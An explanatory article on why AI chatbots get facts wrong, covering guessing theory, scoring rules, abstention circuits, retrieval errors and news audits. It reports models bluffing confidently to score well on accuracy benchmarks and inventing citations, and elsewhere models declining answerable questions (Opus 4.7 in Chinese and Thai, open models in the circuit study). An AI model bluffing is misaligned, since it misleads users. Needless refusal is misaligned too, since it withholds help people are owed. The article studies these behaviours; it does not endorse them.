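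Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. Doubao 2.0 Pro scored 55.7 in Chinese, compared with 44.5 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 led by 48.0 to 27.6 in Japanese and by 58.5 to 30.9 in Thai. Doubao is made by ByteDance, a Chinese company where some of the researchers work. How much a model knows about a culture therefore depends partly on who built it, presumably because developers train on different text.

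A model can also score low in one language because it declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but only 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, where its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 and 51.0. A new version is unlikely to have lost that many facts. Opus 4.7 abstained more than twice as often overall, so it probably declined to answer most of the Chinese and Thai questions. A Thai user gets little help either way, but an abstention is much less likely to mislead them than a wrong answer.

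To test whether the language of a question affects accuracy, Mosolova and Seddah asked models the same 3,300 quiz questions in six languages. On average the models got 51% right in English and in French, but 45% in Dutch. Some models had little or no training in some of the languages, but scores also varied by language among models trained on all six. The gap was smaller in the most multilingual models. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, scored about the same in Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch.

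*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often answered questions about a country better in English than in that country's main language. It tested eight models with 49,280 questions on the geography, culture and history of nine countries, in seven languages. Chen and colleagues found a small effect in the same direction when they translated their questions into English, which raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5. But they could find direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. If that search was thorough, the models must have learned some of these facts from text in the local language and then recalled them more easily when the question was in English.

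## Why does a model guess instead of saying it does not know?

Models often guess even when the instructions discourage it, as on AA-Omniscience. The best-known explanation comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, who published it as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining produces a model that guesses, and that later training does not remove the habit because the tests developers care about reward guessing.

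### Writing a statement and judging one

Pretrained models make few spelling mistakes but many mistakes about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues explain the difference by comparing writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half of the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of erroneous ones. The model marks a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. A model that does badly on this test must also write errors:

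error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model is calibrated. If the model is well calibrated and wrong statements far outnumber right ones, the last two terms are close to zero and the error rate is at least roughly twice the misclassification rate.

Suppose people write about 1,000 birthdays equally often, and a model has seen 800 of them. It gives those 800 true statements the right probability and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 200 people, so each date gets 1 in 365,000. That is just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000 (364 wrong dates for each of 1,000 people), so the model marks the 200 unseen true statements as errors. These are a fifth of the true statements and a tenth of the whole test, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The formula doubles the 10%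 because true statements make up half of the test but all of the text the model imitates. When the model writes about birthdays, a fifth of its statements are about the unseen people and nearly all of these are wrong, so its actual error rate is 19.9%.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, which should only make a model's own errors more common.

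### Calibration

The assumption about calibration matters more. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. The theorem needs only a weaker condition, based on the statements to which the model gives more than the threshold probability. It compares their share of the model's output with their share of the training text. In the birthday example both shares are 80%, so δ is zero.

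Now suppose the model answers "I don't know" about the 200 unseen people, and that this answer never appears in the training text. The model makes no errors. But everything it writes is now above the threshold, compared with 80% of the text, so δ is 20 percentage points and the lower bound drops to zero. A model can therefore avoid errors by answering "I don't know" more often than that answer appears in its training text.

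If δ is not zero, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would make it better at predicting the text, so pretraining tends to remove the mismatch. The OpenAI preprint reproduces a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning. On this account, a pretrained model guesses as a side effect of imitating text well.

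### Facts that appear once

We can't directly count the birthdays missing from a body of text, but we can estimate how often they will come up, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item in a sample is new is about equal to the share of items so far that have occurred exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species logged only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

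If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. It can only guess at these, so we should expect it to get at least about 20% of the later birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the proof can treat the unseen ones as if someone had drawn them at random after training, and no training method could have anticipated them.

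The bound uses facts that appear once only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. It does not imply that models forget facts they have seen once. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that memorises every birthday in its training text, including those that appear once, and guesses the rest. The program is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is about equal to the share of facts seen once. The bound is not useful for capital cities, which all appear many times and which models rarely get wrong.

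The full bound subtracts 2/364 for birthdays and another (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and it holds with 99% probability. For a calibrated model and a 20% share, the bound puts the error rate at 18% or more with 100 million examples, but only 8% or more with a million. It also assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. The researchers expect more errors when the proportions differ, though someone who asks only about celebrities would presumably see fewer.

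Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction in controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, as the theorem would suggest.

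Models also get facts wrong that were in their training data. The titles of academic papers appear on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few should appear only once in the data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, because a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database. The recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured probably belong with these cases, since the models had encoded the facts they failed to recall. The birthday theorem sets only a minimum for a pretrained model's errors on arbitrary facts, and other causes account for the rest.

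### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that answers "10 September" when asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and no chance if it abstains. Guessing therefore gives the best expected score, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses models to grade replies to real users' requests, and its scale may rank an admission of ignorance below a reply with factual errors.

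Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on nearly two-thirds of the questions. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead.

The classic remedy is to subtract L points for each error. If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns p − L(1 − p) on average, while an abstention earns zero. Answering pays only if

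p > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses one point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of three points and 90% for a penalty of nine. A doctor who would subtract five points for a wrong answer about a drug interaction should want an answer only if it is more than 83% likely to be right.

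Test designers have usually applied such penalties without telling the model. The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with negative marking. GPT-5-mini knew more than its cautious answers had shown. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, it almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

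### The experiment with four frontier models

In February 2026 the researchers tested whether accuracy scoring discourages developers from adopting a method that reduces errors. The method was a simple consistency check in which a model answered each SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. A model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one the next time, like the chatbot that gave three titles for Kalai's dissertation.

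The table shows results for questions that did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from two published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

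The check removed between two and four wrong answers for every right answer lost. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out.

When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). The result at zero is less informative than the others because it came from a different check. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

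Stating the rule also helped without any check. A stated penalty of one point raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18, out of a maximum of 100, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. These models adjusted to the stakes, but not enough. With stated penalties of three and nine, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of three means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. Some of it may instead be a failure to work out what the rule implied, which the scores alone can't rule out.

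The experiment shows what each kind of scoring rewards, but not how much leaderboards influence developers, who also have customers to please. The researchers acknowledge that users don't normally state a penalty when they ask something. Still, developers can change how often a model abstains, since most of the drop in wrong answers between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came from answering fewer questions.

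### A default that a familiar name switches off

Research on the internal workings of models suggests that a model can often distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Without this ability, a better scoring rule would only make it abstain at random.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, when someone asks which sport a person plays. A circuit (a group of connected parts inside the network) is active by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, signals that represent a familiar name suppress this circuit and the model answers. If it is about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, the circuit stays active and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" signals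 for Batkin, the model said quite consistently that he plays chess.

The researchers also gave the model an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport, without conversation formatting, and it filled in "pickleball". This fits the idea that guessing comes from pretraining and that post-training adds the reluctance to guess.

The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave a famous one that he did not write, but it declined to name one by a less famous researcher. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The evidence is also limited to a few examples from one model.

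### Why the signal to abstain can lose

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed, along with answerable questions for comparison. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". The sign of the difference matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

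The margin helped predict whether a question could be answered. In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, it was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to every attention head and feed-forward layer. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the dials towards fully on in one run and fully off in another. A median of 5.2% of each model's components resisted this pressure. Those that promoted answering tended to come earlier, and the push towards an answer built up over the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. Those that promoted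 abstention mostly acted later and were often too weak to reverse that push. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold still left many unsupported answers.

The researchers then trained a small separate network to read this circuit and decide whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and the share of answerable questions that the model declined fell from 32% to 12.7%. If half of the questions were answerable, as the figures imply, the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway fell only from about 30% to about 25%. The circuit is therefore stronger evidence that models decline too often than that their guessing is easy to stop.

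These findings don't fully match Anthropic's. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstention seems to be the default, and familiarity overrides it. In the open models, the push to answer comes first, and abstention has to overcome it. The studies used different models and questions, so they may both be right. Nguyen and colleagues also did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as what Kalai's dissertation is called. A model that doesn't know the title might get it wrong through a different mechanism.

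### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Some researchers believe that no training or scoring method could solve the problem. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) set out several proofs that hallucination is inevitable. One uses diagonalisation, a technique from the mathematics of infinite sets. They pair every possible model with a different question and define the correct answer to that question as something other than what the model says. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

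Another proof relies on Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model that must answer yes or no to every such question will be wrong infinitely often. A model of finite size also can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts.

These arguments don't deal properly with abstention. In the diagonal proof, a model that says "I don't know" still counts as wrong, because its output differs from the correct answer. In the proof about programs, the only permitted outputs are 0 and 1, which leaves no way to abstain. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusal only as a sign of incompleteness. Incompleteness is a limitation, but a model that answers "I'm not sure" to a question about a drug interaction has not given the user false information.

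OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Its preprint gives the trivial example of a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. According to the preprint, errors are inevitable only in models that have been through pretraining alone, because good calibration forces those models to make them.

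The diagonal proof may also matter little in practice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model can fail on infinitely many inputs, but point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For instance, a model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would almost never fail in use. They prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as you like. Their result doesn't remove the bound on birthdays, because there isn't enough data for one-off facts, but it does suggest that the data or the training method is to blame rather than a law of computation.

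Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines how much of the impossibility remains when a system may abstain. A system that always abstains is never wrong, so the useful question is how much a system can answer without error. A formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest open. A classical theorem implies that no program can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. It must either make a mistake or abstain on a question that the theory settles. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only. Imamura notes that the theorem cannot be used to infer how often real models hallucinate.

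OpenAI has the stronger argument about inevitability, but its example makes abstention look easier than it is. The database program never errs because it can check whether an entry exists. A language model has no such index, so it has to estimate whether it can answer, and the four frontier models did this poorly when penalties were high. Knowing a little can make the estimate harder. OpenAI observes that a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, whereas one that knows some has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

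### What abstention costs

With the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro lost right answers to 10% of all the questions and avoided wrong answers to 19%. That trade is worthwhile if an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which may not be the case for casual trivia. Cruder ways of deciding when to abstain can lose more right answers. Without the added network, the models in the study by Nguyen and colleagues declined almost a third of the questions they could have answered, and Claude Opus 4.7 apparently withheld many answers in Chinese and Thai that its predecessor gave.

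Training can change how often a model guesses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives some reward for "I don't know" as well as for correct answers. A larger reward for abstaining leads to fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Moderate rewards cut errors significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

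Developers also have to consider whether people will accept a model that says "I don't know" more often. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods, or falsehoods with no warning, to an admission that the model didn't know. If that holds in everyday use, changing the leaderboards won't remove all the pressure to guess.

### Bluffing and confabulation in people

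People guess for similar reasons. The preprint from OpenAI compares models to students who bluff in a written exam, putting "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. Some exams discourage this by subtracting marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. People also learn outside school, where inventing a friend's birthday is embarrassing, but developers mostly judge models by exam-style tests. People are often overconfident too, especially on hard questions, so the models' negative scores at high penalties don't by themselves show that models differ from people.

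Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". In neurology, it means producing false memories without intending to deceive. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking, may describe in detail an outing they took yesterday, when they were in hospital all day. Like a model's false answer, the account is fluent and nothing in it marks it as invented. But such patients have a brain injury or illness and mostly confabulate about their own lives, whereas a model can do it on any subject while working normally.

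## Do web search and supplied documents remove the errors?

Most of the error rates so far come from closed-book tests, but many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. For a single short fact, searching prevents most errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 got 49% from memory. About 3% of the test's items are faulty, so there is little room for improvement.

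Web search also improves longer answers about well-documented subjects. On FActScore, a test in which models write biographies, OpenAI measured an error rate of 3.7% for GPT-5 with thinking when it could not browse the web and 1.0% when it could. Many more errors remain when the subject is obscure or when every claim in a long answer needs a source.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the doctor asks a system with search about clarithromycin and the newly approved drug. Retrieval-augmented generation takes several steps, and each can introduce an error.

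| Step | In the doctor's case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a query | The model writes a query containing both drug names | It misreads a term or builds a false assumption into the query |
| Ranking | A search program scores documents and returns the best few | The leaflet for a similar drug ranks above the right one |
| Reading | The text goes into the context window | The model overlooks the warning about weak kidneys, or the system can't open the file |
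| Composing | The model writes an answer from the text and its own weights | It adds a dose limit that the leaflet doesn't contain |
| Citing | The model attaches a source to each claim | The leaflet exists but doesn't support the claim |

The simplest systems go through these steps once. In agentic search, the model uses the results to choose whether to open a page, try another query or stop. This lets it recover from a bad query, but only if it detects that the results are bad.

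On short questions about the news, most errors come from the search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting. In 38.8% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had failed to find anything relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a related source with different facts and answered from that. For example, one chatbot was asked what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian. It found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%, but the BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7%. When the chatbots did find the right article, they almost always answered correctly.

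Longer answers can go wrong even with the right document in the context window. One part of Google's FACTS benchmark tests whether a model sticks to a document it has received, which researchers call faithfulness. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 69.6% on that part, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. Faithfulness is hard to measure automatically. The company Vectara has ranked models on it since 2023. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara now uses a language model as the judge and gives it examples of hallucinations that people have labelled, because earlier detection methods were too limited.

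### One vector per document

Many search programs rank documents by meaning instead of by shared words. A neural network turns the query and each document into embeddings, which are vectors of d numbers. The program multiplies the query's vector by each document's vector to get a score, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. This is fast because the program can compute the document vectors in advance, but a single vector then has to capture every way a document might be relevant.

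Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that this imposes a limit. From n documents one can choose C(n, k) different sets of k. Suppose that for each of these sets there is some query that scores every document in the set above every other document, by a margin of at least 2γ. If all vectors have length 1, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)<sup>d</sup>, so d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

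The proof is geometric. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors don't overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)<sup>d</sup> of them in d dimensions.

With a typical margin (γ = 0.1) and a million documents, each document's vector needs at least 12 numbers for search to be able to return every possible pair of documents, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 numbers per document, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

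Real systems need more than this minimum. Weller and colleagues used no text and had an algorithm adjust the vectors directly until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 numbers per vector, where the theorem requires only 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 1,024 numbers would be enough for every pair among about 4 million documents, and 4,096 for every pair among about 250 million. They also wrote a deliberately simple test, with documents such as "Jon likes apples" and questions such as "Who likes apples?", and the leading embedding models failed it.

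Nobody needs every possible combination. Documents that answer the same question usually resemble each other, so one query vector can be close to all of them. The limit matters more for requests that join unrelated things, such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", an example from an existing benchmark. An agent could run two searches for that request and combine the results. The theorem doesn't apply to systems that store several vectors per document, or that process the query and the document together, although these take more computing power.

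### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even with search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each answer, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, until there have been three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

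For law, research and medicine, an automated judge samples five claims from each answer, searches for the cited source and reads the full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source can't be found or doesn't support the claim. This is stricter than the usual definition of hallucination, because a true statement with a bad citation also counts. For coding, the judge counts a whole answer as hallucinated if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist. The table gives the percentage of claims, or of coding answers, that were hallucinated.

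| Area | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose for Opus 4.5 in coding and for GPT-5.2 in law, but both increases are small enough to be chance. The error rates without search are probably higher than in ordinary use, because a model without search has to supply its references from memory.

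Search removed most invented references. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But even with search, the source didn't support the content of 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. For example, one claim cited the real SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have missed this error. Part of the problem was that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

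Errors also carried over between turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Coding showed the opposite trend, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

The judge makes mistakes too. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time about the reference and 87.9% of the time about the content. The annotators agreed with each other about the content 92.5% of the time. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better, since Fan and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in the more capable models within each family.

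### Papers chosen by specialists

An answer based on documents can only be as good as those documents. *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya et al., PNAS, 2026) tested how well AI systems understand the literature on high-temperature superconductors, which are ceramics that carry current without resistance at temperatures far higher than physicists had thought possible. After four decades, there is still no agreed explanation for how they do this. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions and graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They looked for balance between rival views, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence, and for relevant images where a system could provide them.

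Four of the six systems (ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5) relied on their training and web search. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the researchers built, answered from 1,726 experimental papers, most of which Guo and colleagues had found through the reference lists of 15 review articles. These two did best, particularly on completeness and evidence.

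They still left out a lot. One question was about the evidence that these materials have a quantum critical point, a type of phase transition at absolute zero. The specialists expected ten kinds of evidence, from specific heat to ultrasound, but the best answers covered only a few.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the papers, because the systems used different models and the researchers had adjusted NotebookLM's instructions to suit expert readers. The models also date from 2024. But the result makes sense, because the specialists had recommended the reviews that determined which papers the system could use. A system that searches the open web has to select reliable sources itself.

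### Very long inputs

Another option is to skip the search and put everything in the context window. Accuracy can then fall as the text gets longer, especially if the question shares no words with the relevant passage. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested this. In one example, a long text mentions that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model has to say who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of questions correctly with short texts but only 69.7% with 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell below half of their short-text scores.

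*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) tested for a different failure, inventing evidence, by asking models 204 questions about a figure that the document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%, while an agent version of Claude Fable 5 scored 100%. So the best models of 2026 rarely invent a missing figure, even in very long inputs. But a model could get full marks and still overlook figures that are in the document, so we can't tell from these scores whether the weakness found in *NoLiMa* has gone away.

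### Chatbots and the news

The BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and had its journalists grade the assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to Tech.co's *Study*, the journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers, and factual errors in 19% of those that cited BBC content. They also graded impartiality and how the answers represented BBC content, so the 51% is not simply an error rate. Later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC repeated the exercise with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and found significant issues in 45% of about 3,000 answers.

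The chatbots did much better in Stanford HAI's February 2026 audit, where the best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% of the questions correctly. The questions were multiple-choice, and accuracy was 16 to 17% lower when the researchers removed the options. The chatbots' average accuracy was only 79.3% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five regional services. They read Hindi well, but their searches often returned English-language pages instead of the Hindi article.

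Small mistakes in the questions reduced accuracy more. The researchers changed one detail in each question, such as by attributing a statement to the wrong person. The four models in this part of the audit had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered just 55% of the questions correctly, so it often flagged the mistake and still chose a wrong answer.

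By contrast, chatbots mostly debunked the false premises in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that they did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says the test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Fact-checkers often write about propaganda of this kind, so a search can find their corrections. They don't publish corrections of details that a user has misremembered from that morning's news, which may explain why the two tests had such different results.

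Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses the answers to 22 of them, from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, answers to the same question were inconsistent over time, which someone who asks only once cannot notice.

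In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims just before it published a fact check, and asked again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair window for a real one gave the correct answer once the fact check was online. But Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to describe real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. Grok withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

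Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. OpenAI and Google both objected that the charity had used developer access instead of the products most people use, and Google added that its models were out of date. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, which matters because most of the errors were about pictures and videos.

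### Does stored knowledge still matter?

A model that can look things up may not need to remember much, and the FACTS scores give some support to this view. From memory, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6%, a gap of almost 46 points. With search, they got 83.8% and 73.2%, a gap of less than 11 points. The two parts of the benchmark use different questions, so the scores don't show how much search helped either model, but they do suggest that a poor memory matters less when search is available.

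The opposing view is that a model needs knowledge to search well. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, it gave the example of a question about "MCP". In AI this means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, but a model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence". The example may be weaker than it seems, since a search for "MCP" plus a few words from the question would probably have found the right meaning. The answer about Indian seafarers is a harder case, because the 10–12% figure came from a page on the right subject and looked plausible.

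A model also has to detect when it needs to search. In a separate experiment without search, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models abstained more often on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works leave faint traces in the training data, which make a model more likely to guess. If the same traces affect the decision to search, a model will tend to skip the search for facts it has only partly learned. Developers could make it search every time, but this would slow down many answers that would have been right without a search.

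Another objection is that there are too many claims to check. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check the roughly 120 claims in ten of the HalluHard answers. The automated judge took up to five rounds of searching per claim, but its search calls for ten answers cost only about 11 cents, plus the cost of running the judge model. A system could therefore check every statement it makes if the user is willing to wait, so this objection is mostly about speed and cost. Such checks will still miss some errors, given how often the judge and the human annotators disagreed about content.

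Checking a claim against a source also doesn't help if the source is wrong. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. In Full Fact's trial, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. Someone who knows that British monarchs keep out of politics would have been suspicious of those articles, and a model that used the same knowledge might have flagged them as doubtful.

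## Can a model learn new facts after it has been trained?

A web search gives a model a new fact for one conversation but doesn't change the model's weights. Getting a fact into the weights usually takes many exposures, and doing it after the original training can damage facts already stored there. People forget much of what they hear, but someone who hears once on the radio that the country has a new prime minister will often still know it a month later, and can work out that the old one has left the official residence.

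### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a version of ChatGPT with a September 2024 cutoff replied that this had not happened. Two days later it answered the same question correctly by searching the web, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

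A model may know much less about the last year or two before its stated cutoff than about earlier years. *Dated Data* (2024) uses the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model knows a given source. A model with a stated cutoff of 2023 might know the tax code only as it stood in 2022. This happens partly because new crawls of the web contain many old pages. The filters developers use to remove duplicates also miss some near-identical copies, so old versions of a page can build up in the training text.

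*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measures models' effective cutoffs with 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, scoring each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for those up to December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Its declared cutoff of January 2025 was about right, but it knew less about events from the almost two years before that date. Part of the reason may be that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contained less about recent ones. Scores for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B dropped sharply for events from September 2023 on, well before its declared cutoff in 2024, and it declined to answer only 32% of the questions about later events. When asked for its own cutoff, it gave September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that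 a model may also know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff.

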